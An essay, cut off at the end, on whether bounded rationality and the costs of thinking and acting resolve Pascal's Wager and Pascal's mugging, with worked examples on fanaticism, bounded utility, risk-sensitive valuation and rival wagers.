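# Pascal's Wager and Bounded Rationality: Do the Costs of Thinking and Acting Resolve It?

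## The Wager, its finite version, and the reply from limited agents

Pascal's Wager is an argument that a rational person should believe in God, or at least take steps towards believing, even if the evidence for God's existence is poor. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal left it in the unfinished notes that became his *Pensées*. He argued that belief is the better bet because the believer stakes only finite things and may gain an infinite reward. Philosophers still argue about the Wager, partly because it bears on religion and partly because the same reasoning applies to any remote possibility with a big enough payoff.

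A common reply is that real people have limited time and ability to calculate, so they should attend to what is probable and ignore far-fetched possibilities. People who give this reply usually make several claims at once, and whether it defeats the argument or only describes how busy people cope with it depends on which claim they mean.

### Pascal's table

Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. For someone who values each dollar at one unit of utility, the bet has an expected utility of 4.5 (half of 10 minus half of 1) and declining has an expected utility of 0, so that person should bet.

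The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the standard reconstruction of Pascal's own bet:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The three f's can be any finite numbers. The argument needs three premises: that the table is correct, that rationality requires p to be greater than zero (and not infinitesimally small), and that rationality requires the action with the highest expected utility. It also needs some arithmetic for ∞. Adding a finite number to ∞ leaves ∞, and so does multiplying ∞ by any positive number. The two rows then come to:

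- Wager for God: (∞ × p) + (f₁ × (1 − p)) = ∞
- Wager against God: (f₂ × p) + (f₃ × (1 − p)) = some finite number

Whether an ordinary bet is worth taking depends on the probability of winning as well as the payoffs, but in Pascal's Wager any probability above zero leads to the same advice. An agnostic who puts the probability of God's existence at one half should wager the same way as an atheist who puts it at one in a trillion trillion. The argument doesn't apply to someone who sets the probability at exactly zero, but many philosophers reject that option because they accept regularity, the principle that no coherent hypothesis should get probability zero.

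Pascal also foresaw the complaint that religion demands too much. His imaginary opponent objects that "I may perhaps wager too much", and Pascal answers that "what you stake is finite". In the table, a demanding religious life makes f₁ smaller than f₃, perhaps much smaller, but does not change the top row's total.

### Taking infinity out

The obvious objection is to the Wager's use of infinite utility. Standard versions of expected utility theory don't allow it because they assume continuity, which means that if you prefer salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, some gamble between salvation and nothing must be exactly as good as the dollar. If salvation has infinite utility, no such gamble exists, because the gamble is better than the dollar at any probability of salvation above zero and worse at zero.

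Mixed strategies raise a second difficulty, which Hájek and Jackson work through. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, your expected utility is half of ∞, which is ∞. It is still ∞ if you wager for God only if your ticket wins a lottery with a million tickets. If each of these plans is as good as wagering outright, Pascal's premises do not show that you should wager outright rather than follow one of them.

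Even if the Wager misuses infinity, a large finite reward does nearly everything Pascal wanted. As Hájek and Jackson point out, the Wager has a finite audience, so there is a lowest positive probability that anyone in it gives to God's existence. A reward large enough to persuade someone with that probability will also persuade everyone else who gives God's existence a positive probability.

How big is that? Put a finite reward F where the ∞ stood. Wagering for God then has the higher expected utility whenever

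F > f₂ + (f₃ − f₁) × (1 − p)/p.

Suppose someone who wagers for God loses 5 units if God does not exist, someone who wagers against God gains nothing if God exists, and the most sceptical member of the audience sets p at one in a trillion. Any reward above about 5 trillion units then makes wagering for God the better choice, even for the sceptic. Because such a reward can be finite, continuity holds again. Mixed strategies are also no longer a problem, since someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager gets only half the expected gain of someone who wagers outright.

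Philosophers know the finite argument best as Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, coined the name in a 2007 blog post, and Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a short dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses. When the mugger raises the offer, Pascal sensibly replies that the more the man promises, the less likely he is to deliver, since he probably does not have that much money.

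So the mugger changes his story and says he has magical powers that can provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance (10⁻¹⁶) that the man has such powers and would use them to keep any promise he made, however extravagant. The mugger makes his offer only after Pascal has settled on this probability. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, minus the one day given up. When Pascal mentions his doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

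The order of the questions matters a good deal, because Pascal commits himself to a probability for promises of any size, and the mugger can then make the promise as large as he likes. To resist at this point, Pascal would have to let the probability fall at least as fast as the promise grows, so that a reward ten times larger always gets at most a tenth of the credence. There may be good reasons to think it should fall that fast, but the objection that infinity is a confused idea doesn't show this.

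Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, rebuilds the mugging without magic, using plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action, such as buying someone a pint, affects the future of humanity.

### The stranger's offer

A simpler case than Bostrom's makes the calculation easier. A stranger asks a passer-by for 5 units of value and promises 10¹⁵ units in return. The passer-by thinks there is a one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) chance that handing over the 5 units will bring the reward. Refusing brings no reward. The passer-by could also use 1 unit to look into the stranger's story before deciding.

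Paying without looking has an expected gain of

10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ − 5 = 1,000 − 5 = 995 units,

and walking on has an expected gain of 0. The margin is wide: a reward of 5 × 10¹² would already have covered the price, and the stranger offers 200 times that. All the same, the passer-by who pays will end up 5 units poorer with probability 0.999999999999. Most people would walk on and feel no need to defend it.

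### Fanaticism

The stranger's promise is a Pascalian hypothesis, meaning that it is very unlikely to be true but, if true, would give some action an enormous or infinite payoff. Fanaticism is the general thesis that such payoffs can outweigh their low probability. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that getting V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

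Because V comes after ε and v in that definition, a fanatic can refuse to pay this particular stranger. He might think 10¹⁵ units is too little at one in a trillion and hold out for 10⁴⁰. Rejecting fanaticism requires the stronger claim that, for some probability and some sure good, no finite reward would be enough. So a reply that has the passer-by refuse an offer of 10¹⁵ units but pay at 10³⁰ only raises the reward the stranger must offer.

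Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit is committed to fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give a short proof for a nearly identical thesis that they call recklessness. If a payoff has probability ε and is more than 1/ε times as good as the sure thing, it has the higher expected value. The proof fails if utility has a maximum, which is why bounding utility is one of the standard ways to avoid fanaticism.

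The same reasoning applies to charity. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, compares saving one life for certain with a 10⁻²⁶ probability of saving 10²⁷ lives. The second option saves ten lives in expectation but will almost certainly save nobody.

Rejecting fanaticism as absurd also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a man on his deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years at 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten, cuts the chance by 0.1%, and looks worthwhile. After 50,000 swaps, the man has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and he dies that night.

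To keep him from ending up there, one must either hold that at some point no increase in the reward, however vast, could make up for a slight extra risk, or deny that "better than" carries over from one swap to the next (transitivity). Beckstead and Thomas call the first view timidity and find it implausible for many kinds of goods, but they are not inclined to deny transitivity either. Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is the most plausible view left. The passer-by who walks on therefore takes a popular but contested position.

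### Agents with limits

The reply from limited agents starts instead with the person who has to choose. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the social scientist Herbert Simon criticised the "economic man" of economic theory, who has ample knowledge of his surroundings, settled preferences, and the skill to work out which option ranks highest. Simon proposed replacing this kind of rationality with one that fits the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have in the environments where they live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this proposal two years later.

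Taken literally, expected utility theory requires a person to list the options and everything that might follow from each, then assign every outcome a value and a probability. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in choices of any complexity. In chess, he calculated that the next sixteen moves from a mid-game position (eight by each player) can go in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position, and exploring only the lines that bear on it, he cut the number to fewer than 100. A player who works this way stops at the first good move they find. Similarly, someone selling a house can set an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it.

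Simon's paper already contains several parts of the reply to Pascal. Agents examine options one after another and need not reach the end of the list. They simplify their model of the situation until they can compute with it. If gathering information uses resources, they must also decide how much to gather. A footnote describes a case even closer to that of the stranger. Simon had given students and friends a problem in which the payoff depended heavily on a very uncertain event. They disliked the option that promised either a very large profit or ruin, with a probability nobody could compute, and tried to invent safer options that the problem did not allow.

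However, that describes what people do. Simon separated the question of how an organism should behave given its limits from the question of how its choices would look from "the mountain-top of a more complete model", and he thought both worth asking. The statistician I. J. Good had pointed out in 1952 that rational rules take effort to apply. Yet in their early writings both men kept expected utility as the standard for rational choice, as the encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality notes. A defender of the Wager can accept everything Simon observed about chess players and house sellers and still ask what the passer-by ought to do.

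Limited agents face two kinds of cost, which the reply often fails to distinguish. The cost of thinking is what an agent gives up by gathering and processing information before it acts. The same entry quotes an example from Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what he already knows, so the theory, strictly applied, requires him to compute it, even if the computing costs more than the prize is worth. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

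The cost of acting is what an agent gives up by acting, including the alternatives it no longer has the resources for. In the stranger's offer, looking into the story has a thinking cost of 1 unit, and paying has an acting cost of 5 units. Someone who says "I haven't time for this" is objecting to the thinking cost, while someone who says "I can't spare the money" is objecting to the acting cost. Anyone who investigates loses the 1 unit whatever he then decides, but he loses the 5 units only if he pays.

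### Five claims in one reply

"I am a limited being, so I ignore the stranger" sounds like a single thought. It can mean any of these:

1. Subtract the costs from the value. The passer-by sets the price of paying, and of investigating if he does that, against the expected reward.
2. Examine probable hypotheses first. The passer-by starts from the likelihood that the man is a fraud, and turns to vast hidden powers only if there is time left.
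3. Leave remote hypotheses out of the model. When the passer-by pictures the decision, he gives it no column for "the stranger can do what he says".
4. Count probabilities below some threshold as zero. The column is there, with 10⁻¹² written at the top, and the passer-by treats that figure as 0 because it is below, say, one in a billion.
5. Give less credence to hypotheses that need more computation. A world in which someone can hand out 10¹⁵ units on request may take enormous computing power to run, and if so, 10⁻¹² was too generous.

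These proposals are separate, and a person can accept one and reject another. Subtracting costs changes the payoffs. A rule about what to examine first changes only the order of work, so a passer-by with enough time may still consider the stranger's claim, do the multiplication and pay. Leaving a hypothesis out of the model means deciding without giving it a probability, whereas applying a threshold means judging its probability and then disregarding it if it is too low. A being with unlimited time and memory could also adopt a threshold, so it is not clear what thresholds have to do with human limits.

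Giving less credence to computation-heavy hypotheses is the only one of the five that would lower the probability of 10⁻¹² itself. At a reward of 10¹⁵ units, the probability would have to fall below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, a two-hundredth of the original figure, before paying stopped being worthwhile. If the stranger then multiplied the promised reward by a thousand, the probability would have to fall again.

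Hardly anyone objects to counting costs or to starting with likely explanations. Treating a probability as zero when one believes it is greater than zero is much more controversial. I suspect the reply persuades people because it presents these claims together, which makes the controversial one seem somewhat more reasonable.

### What a resolution would have to show

A resolution has to show that walking on is the right choice. Pascal could agree that walking on is understandable, and that nobody could blame a tired person for it, but he was asking which bet is better. The resolution should also hold if the stranger offers more, because otherwise he will.

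The passer-by's reason for choosing a threshold must not depend on the particular story he wants to dismiss. If he adopts a threshold of 10⁻¹¹ only because it excludes a probability of 10⁻¹², he has restated his verdict without justifying it. If another stranger then tells him a slightly more believable story, he will need either a new threshold or a reason for keeping the old one.

Sensible people do guard against some small risks. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and removes a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million units. Its expected gain is 100 − 5 = 95 units, and going without it looks reckless. But the stranger's offer has an expected gain of 995 units, about ten times as much. A satisfactory reply must therefore explain why we should buy the precaution but refuse the stranger's offer.

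The feeling that a chance is too small to bother about is not enough to justify ignoring it, because people can feel this way about a 1 percent chance, which is ten billion times the probability that the stranger keeps his word. Wilkinson cites studies in which many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss.

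## Subtracting the costs of thinking and acting

Subtracting costs is the least controversial of the five claims, and Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, puts it into a short formula. He evaluates programs, by which he means any procedure that takes in information and ends in an action, and he scores a program π by

V(π) = U(π) − C(π).

U(π) is the program's average performance on its task. C(π) is the cost of running it in time, energy, memory and other resources. Icard ultimately understands this cost as the value of whatever else the agent could have done with those resources. If the action also has a cost, the quality of the decision is its expected utility minus the costs of thinking and acting.

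An old objection is that this leads to a regress. To find the program with the highest score, the agent would have to think about how much to think, and that thinking also has a cost. Icard answers that the formula is for assessing the agent from outside, so nobody has to solve it before acting. A person who follows a good habit without reflection can score very well, and sometimes the best program doesn't deliberate at all.

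### Choosing an algorithm

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, build a full decision theory on this idea. Their agent chooses a Turing machine (an idealised computer program), which determines the action. Each machine has a complexity on each input, a number that can represent its running time, memory use, length or the difficulty of finding it. The agent's utility depends on the state of the world, the action and the complexity, and the agent picks the machine with the highest expected utility. Utility may be the payoff minus the complexity, but the model also allows other forms, such as one with a heavy penalty for missing a deadline.

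In their main example, someone sees a whole number and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. Suppose a reliable test would take work that the person would pay c dollars to avoid. Testing is then worth 1,000 − c dollars, which is better than passing only if c is below 999. Many people would pass on all but the easiest numbers, which is the right choice if the arithmetic is laborious enough.

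Whether a number is prime already follows from what the agent knows, as does the digit of π in Savage's bet. Halpern and Pass therefore let the agent give some probability to "impossible" states, in which a number that is not prime counts as prime.

Another of Halpern and Pass's examples is closer to Pascal's Wager. A safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000 and opens with a combination of 40 binary digits, so there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. The agent has time to try 2²⁰ of them, about a million. The chance of success is 2⁻²⁰, so they value the attempt at 2⁻²⁰ × $1,000,000, or about 95 cents. If the attempt took $2 worth of effort, the agent should leave the safe alone. If the secret were worth ten times as much, the attempt would be worth about $9.50 and the agent should try. The model values even a long shot at its full probability times the prize, then subtracts the cost of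 the attempt.

### The break-even reward

Suppose the passer-by spends 1 unit looking into the stranger's story, finds nothing that changes his mind either way, and pays the 5 units. His total cost is 6, and his expected gain from a reward of R units is

10⁻¹² × R − 6.

This is positive once R exceeds 6 × 10¹². At the stranger's figure of 10¹⁵, it is 994 units, compared with 995 for someone who pays immediately, so the cost of thinking reduces the expected value of paying by one unit.

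For any finite cost c and probability p above zero, the break-even reward is c/p, which is also finite. Suppose the stranger asks for everything the passer-by owns, say a million units. At a probability of 10⁻¹², the reward has to exceed 10¹⁸ units, so the stranger only has to name a bigger number. Larger numbers take more effort to understand, but this effort grows slowly, since each extra zero takes only a moment to read and multiplies the reward by ten. If the reward is infinite, as in Pascal's own table, there is no break-even point, because subtracting a finite stake or a finite cost of thinking leaves the expected value infinite.

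The cost of thinking has a further weakness as a reason for walking on. Paying the stranger at once takes no more thought than refusing him at once, so in Halpern and Pass's model the two machines could have the same complexity. A high cost of thinking is therefore a reason to stop deliberating, but it does not favour one quick response over the other. (Whether a further step of thought would improve the decision by more than it costs is a separate matter, the value of computation.)

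### Putting a ceiling on utility

The calculation changes if utility has a maximum B. A chance p can then add at most p × B to an action's expected utility, so the passer-by should ignore the offer whenever

p < c/B.

With a cost of 6 and a maximum of a million units, this means ignoring any probability below 6 × 10⁻⁶. The stranger's probability of one in a trillion is six million times smaller. His offer is worth at most a millionth of a unit, whatever he promises.

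The probability threshold c/B rises and falls with the price. If the stranger asked for only a ten-millionth of a unit, the passer-by should pay. Kosonen (2022) similarly observes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that bounded utility doesn't fully protect the victim of Pascal's mugging, because even a tiny chance of the best possible outcome is worth something. It limits what the mugger can take with one offer, though she adds that the limit may fail if he makes repeated offers.

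This result depends almost entirely on the ceiling. Without it, the stranger could overcome the cost of 6 by promising more. Cutting the cost to 1 while keeping the ceiling wouldn't change the result, because the passer-by should still ignore any probability below one in a million, and the stranger's is a million times smaller than that.

A ceiling must also be high enough to justify sensible precautions, such as the one that costs 5 units and removes a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million. If losses, like gains, cannot exceed a million units, the precaution saves at most 1 unit in expectation, and the passer-by should refuse it along with the stranger's offer. If the limit on both gains and losses is 100 million, the precaution is again worth 100 units and the stranger's offer is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a unit. So a range of limits gives the answers most people want in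 both cases. But the passer-by needs some reason besides those answers to think the true limit falls in that range.

### The case for a ceiling

The main argument for bounded utility is that standard decision theory already requires it. Suppose there is no best outcome. We can then list prizes, each at least twice as good as the one before, and make a lottery that gives the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. Every prize adds at least as much to the expected utility as the first, so the total is infinite. As Kosonen explains, this violates the continuity axiom in the same way as Pascal's heaven. The finite version of the Wager avoided that objection because it had only one large finite reward, but if there are finite rewards of every size, we can make a lottery over them with infinite expected utility.

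This kind of lottery is called a St. Petersburg game. In the classic version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins a prize that doubles with every toss, so the expected prize is infinite. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that an extra ducat matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so that utility grows only as the logarithm of wealth. According to Muller and Marwala (2019), *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox*, Menger showed in 1934 that expected utility can still be infinite if the prizes grow fast enough. If the prize for finishing on toss k is e raised to the power 2ᵏ, its logarithm is 2ᵏ and its probability is 1/2ᵏ, so each possible ending adds 1 to the expected utility and the sum is infinite. To prevent this, either utility or the number of tosses must have a limit.

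Kosonen also describes how someone with no ceiling on utility can lose money needlessly. This person has a ticket for a slightly improved St. Petersburg game. Once he learns his winnings, which are bound to be finite, he will pay $100 to exchange them for a fresh game, whose expected utility is infinite. He foresees this and pays $50 now to prevent any further offers. He could have kept his original ticket for free by declining every trade.

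### The case against it

The trouble starts when we ask what a ceiling means for things that seem to add up, such as happy lives. Take a function that turns an amount of value x into utility and levels off just below a million:

u(x) = 10⁶ × x / (x + 10⁶).

A billion units of value for certain has a utility of about 999,001. A 99.9 percent chance of any larger amount has an expected utility below 999,000. If each life counts as one unit, someone with this function would therefore choose saving a billion lives for certain over a 99.9 percent chance of saving a billion billion. Beckstead and Thomas call this kind of preference timidity.

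Kosonen gives a series of such cases, several of them taken from Beckstead and Thomas. In one, a coin toss gives many happy lives on heads and a headache on tails. The alternative gives far more happy lives on heads and two headaches on tails. With the function above, a trillion units' worth of happy lives brings utility to within about 1 unit of its ceiling. If a headache lowers utility by 2 units, no number of further happy lives on heads can make up for a second headache on tails. Similarly, if utility also has a floor, an extra lollipop can make up for an equal chance of a vast number of additional miserable lives.

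Remote history can also matter. If humanity's past went very well, the world may already be close to the ceiling, so further benefits count for little. An act that produces a few happy lives only if the past was mediocre may therefore be better than one that produces a great many only if the past went very well, even when the past probably did go very well.

Kosonen shows that bounded utility conflicts with *ex ante* Pareto when combined with the view that one population is better than another whenever it contains more total well-being. *Ex ante* Pareto is the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Because total well-being has no obvious limit, the combined view needs a function like u to convert it into bounded utility, and such a function has to flatten out somewhere.

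One of Kosonen's examples, with numbers added, concerns Alice, who has 100 units of well-being, and a large group of other people. If a coin lands heads, the others have excellent lives worth a billion units in total, and if it lands tails, they have neutral lives worth 0. Alice can take a gamble that gives her 20 more units on heads and takes away 10 on tails. The gamble is good for her, even if we apply u to her well-being alone, and it doesn't affect anyone else. But on heads u is already near its ceiling, so her 20 units add only about 0.00002 to it, while on tails u is far below the ceiling and her loss lowers it by almost 10. A chooser who maximises the expected value of u must therefore refuse the gamble, even though refusing is worse for Alice and better for nobody. Kosonen argues that any function with both a ceiling and a floor must produce some such case, whatever the individuals'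 attitudes to risk.

Many of these objections concern value spread over many people, so they apply less clearly to the passer-by, who is only one person. It is less strange to say that a single life can only be so good than to say that a billion people matter less because another billion are already happy. However, Pascal was offering an eternal life, and he would ask why its value should stop at B.

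Muller and Marwala mention a suggestion from the St. Petersburg literature that even an infinite prize has finite utility for people, because they have only so much time to enjoy it. This would connect the ceiling to human limits. The point is fair for prizes of money, but it works less well against a promise of heaven, since an afterlife would remove the limit on time. The ceiling needs some other defence, and a slow or forgetful agent has no more reason to accept a ceiling than an agent with unlimited powers of calculation.

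### Why people go without insurance

Economists have used the cost of thinking to explain why people neglect remote possibilities. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, note that people often don't insure themselves against unlikely but very large losses, even when premiums are favourable. They assume that people maximise expected utility but that finding out the true probability of a rare event has a cost, in money or in time and trouble. This cost acts as a threshold that can keep people from buying insurance.

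Suppose a homeowner has a one-in-a-thousand chance this year of a flood that would do $200,000 of damage. The expected loss is $200, so a policy for $150 would save $50 on average. If finding out the probability takes $80 worth of effort, that is more than the policy would save. The homeowner who doesn't look into it is sensible, although someone who already knew the odds would do well to buy the policy.

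If the flood were ten times as costly and the policy ten times as expensive, the saving would rise to $500 while the search would still cost $80, so the homeowner should look. This model can explain why people ignore a rare event with moderate stakes, but a fixed search cost matters less as the stakes grow. Kunreuther and Pauly say that insurers and state regulators can also offset the search cost in several ways, and the stranger could do the same by paying the passer-by a unit to hear him out.

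Search costs may also not fully explain how people buy insurance. In a later survey, *Insurance Decision-Making and Market Behavior* (2005), Kunreuther and Pauly report that many people who would benefit from cover go without it, while others buy cover they do not appear to need.

### A price for changing one's mind

So far the cost of thinking has been a figure that someone has to fill in. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive a formula for it. Their agent starts with a probability P₀(a) of taking each action a before thinking about it, something like a habit, and thinking changes these probabilities. They assume that the cost of a change depends only on the probabilities, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that it costs more to reach a less probable state. Only a logarithm meets all these conditions.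 To become certain of taking action a, the agent must pay

log(1/P₀(a)) / β,

where log is the natural logarithm and a higher β means cheaper thinking. An agent who makes the best trade-off between expected utility and this cost will choose each action with a probability proportional to

P₀(a) × exp(βU(a)).

When β is very large, the agent almost always picks the best action. When β is close to zero, the agent acts from habit.

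Suppose the passer-by would hand money to such a stranger only once in a million encounters, so that P₀ = 10⁻⁶, and let β = 1. The cost of becoming certain to pay is log(10⁶), or about 14 units, and the expected gain from paying is 995, so he pays almost every time. If thinking is a hundred times as costly (β = 0.01), the cost rises to about 1,400 units and he pays in only about 2 percent of encounters. If the stranger then multiplies the reward by ten, the expected gain rises to 9,995 and the passer-by again pays almost every time. The cost of choosing an action has an upper limit that depends on the agent's habits, and a large enough promised reward will exceed it. The exception is an action with P₀ = 0, which the agent never takes because it was never among the options.

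*Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) treats the logarithm as a special case within a wider family of costs, some of which are much steeper. Under one that uses squared probabilities, becoming certain to pay would cost the passer-by about a million units at β = 1. That outweighs the expected value of an offer of 10¹⁵ units, but not that of an offer of 10¹⁹, which is 10 million.

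### Heaven and hell under caution

Ortega and Braun also use their mathematics for events that the agent doesn't control. P₀(x) is then the agent's belief that outcome x will happen, and the value of a gamble is

V = (1/β) × log Σ P₀(x) exp(βU(x)),

where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. As β approaches zero, V becomes ordinary expected utility. A positive β describes an optimist, who gives good outcomes extra weight, and a negative β describes a pessimistic or risk-averse agent. The negative version looks promising for someone who is wary of the stranger. Ortega and Braun do not discuss Pascal, and the figures that follow come from putting the stranger's odds into their formula with β = −α, where a larger α means more caution.

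A chance p of gaining G units is worth

−(1/α) × log(1 − p + p × exp(−αG)).

As G grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the value never rises above −log(1 − p)/α. For a small p, this is about p/α. With α = 1 and p = 10⁻¹², even an unlimited reward is worth only a trillionth of a unit, so the passer-by walks on whatever the stranger promises.

Now suppose the stranger threatens instead. If the passer-by refuses, there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he will lose L units. The sign in the exponential flips, and the threat counts as a certain loss of

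(1/α) × log(1 − p + p × exp(αL)),

which for a large L is close to L − log(1/p)/α. With α = 1, the second term is only about 27.6:

| Threatened loss L | Expected loss | Counts as a certain loss of |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00000000002 | 0.0005 |
| 30 | 0.00000000003 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.00000000005 | 22.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000001 | 972.4 |

A passer-by who would not give 5 units for a one-in-a-trillion chance of heaven would give up to 972 units to avoid the same chance of losing 1,000. Making him less cautious only means that the threat has to be larger. At α = 0.01, threats below about 2,800 units have little effect, but he still treats a threat of a million as a loss of more than 997,000. If he is an optimist instead (β = 1), threats no longer sway him, but he values the stranger's original promise of 10¹⁵ units at nearly 10¹⁵.

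The result is lopsided because valuing gambles by the cautious formula is mathematically the same as maximising the expected value of 1 − exp(−αU), which can never exceed 1 but has no lower limit. The passer-by's caution therefore puts a ceiling on utility, which lets him dismiss heaven, but it doesn't limit how bad hell can be. If Pascal's table gave unbelievers an infinite loss in place of the finite f₂, a passer-by who reasoned this way would have to wager for God.

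## Scarce resources and the choice between rival wagers

If utility has no upper limit, no finite loss can outweigh an infinite reward. But people have only one life, and if several religions promise heaven, following one may mean losing the chance of another's heaven. Limits on time and money might then matter even to someone who accepts infinite utilities.

### What the wagerer gives up

Pascal described the stake in two ways. In the middle of his argument, the player stakes a whole earthly life and "must give all". At the end, Pascal asks what harm could come of wagering for God, and answers that the convert will become humble, grateful, truthful and a sincere friend, will miss only the "poisonous pleasures" of glory and luxury, and will gain even in this life. If so, wagering requires no net sacrifice and is better whether or not God exists, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy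 notes, the choice no longer depends on probabilities.

There is some evidence that religion brings benefits in this life. Jackson, in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, cites Justin McBrayer (2014), who collected studies in which theists did better than others in happiness, health, length of life, relationships and charitable giving. She also warns against expecting too much, because the Bible tells Christians to expect hardship, Judaism forbids idolatry even on pain of death, and saints have often lived in poverty or died as martyrs. Studies of people who already believe are a poor guide to how a sceptic would fare if he took up religion as a bet. Two hours of services a week for forty years would take more than 4,000 hours, which he might have spent on a project of his own.

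Wagering also damages his judgement. Pascal advised unbelievers to take holy water and attend mass, and he admitted that this "will deaden your acuteness". (The French, "vous abêtira", literally means "will make you a beast".) W. K. Clifford argued in 1877 that people who believe things on insufficient evidence also harm society by encouraging credulity.

Jackson and Rogers (2019) suggest putting such costs into the calculation in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*. The wagerer multiplies the reward by the probability that his attempt to convert will succeed, and subtracts something for breaking a rule about honest belief. But neither step matters in Pascal's own arithmetic, because the total stays infinite.

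### Rival heavens

Pascal's table includes only one god. Diderot objected in the eighteenth century that an imam could use the same reasoning, and in 1966 James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more gods. He imagined, for every real number *x*, a god who prefers contemplating *x* to any other activity. According to a note in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such rivals must also offer infinite rewards, since otherwise betting on Pascal's God would still have the higher expected value.

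Some rival wagers reward unbelief. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober (1994) imagined undiscovered laws of nature that give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. If the wrong choice brings infinite punishment under every worldview, as in Jackson and Rogers's tables, each option has some chance of ∞ and some chance of −∞, so its expected utility is undefined. If the punishments are finite, every religion with a positive probability has the same expected utility, ∞.

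Mixed strategies, such as tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, add many more options to the tie at infinite expected utility. Anthony Duff (1986) and Alan Hájek (2003) saw that the coin is unnecessary. Someone who ignores the Wager and goes out for a hamburger might still become a believer one day, and that small chance, multiplied by ∞, gives going out for a hamburger infinite expected utility. A determined effort to remain an atheist also has infinite expected utility, because it might fail. Duff concluded that he had no reason to try to make himself more likely to believe.

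Infinite utility makes finite costs, as well as probabilities, irrelevant to the choice between gambles on heaven. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, shows that it violates two axioms of expected utility theory besides continuity. One requires us to prefer better prizes when the probabilities are the same. But if two gambles offer the same chance of heaven, and one otherwise pays a dollar while the other pays nothing, both have infinite expected utility, so the dollar makes no difference. The other axiom requires us to prefer a better chance of the better prize, but a 99.9999 percent chance of heaven and a 0.0001 percent chance also have equal expected utility. By this reasoning, the passer-by has no reason to pay the stranger, but he also has no reason to look before he crosses the road.

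Bradley Monton (2011) tried to answer the objection that one could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the tosser has the same reason to toss again, so sooner or later he will get heads and wager for God. This argument does not work for every sequence of gambles. Someone who rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided die and so on, wagering for God only on a 1, has just an even chance of ever doing so. Kenny Easwaran and Monton answered that an idealised agent could roll uncountably many times and would then wager with probability 1, and that real people should do what this agent would eventually do. But anyone who appeals to human limits will ask why a person with a few decades to live should imitate such an agent.

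Doubting Pascal's premises does not help. If someone gives them a one-in-a-billion chance of all being true, all of that person's options tie again, because a billionth of ∞ is still ∞. Hájek calls this Pascal's Revenge.

### Ranking acts by their chance of heaven

George Schlesinger (1994) proposed a natural repair, which is to choose the act with the best chance of the infinite reward when expected utilities are infinite. Wagering outright then beats tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, and a religion with a probability of 10⁻³ beats one with a probability of 10⁻⁶ if both promise the same heaven.

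Bartha finds the principle plausible, but agrees with earlier critics that it looks ad hoc unless it belongs to a systematic theory of preference. Hájek and Jackson also ask what the options are. If an act is better the more likely it is to end in wagering, the options include trying to wager and intending to wager, and it isn't obvious which makes wagering most likely.

Bartha's relative utilities are meant to supply the system. He stops giving each outcome a utility of its own and works with ratios, which compare two outcomes A and B from a baseline Z. With finite utilities the ratio is

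(u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

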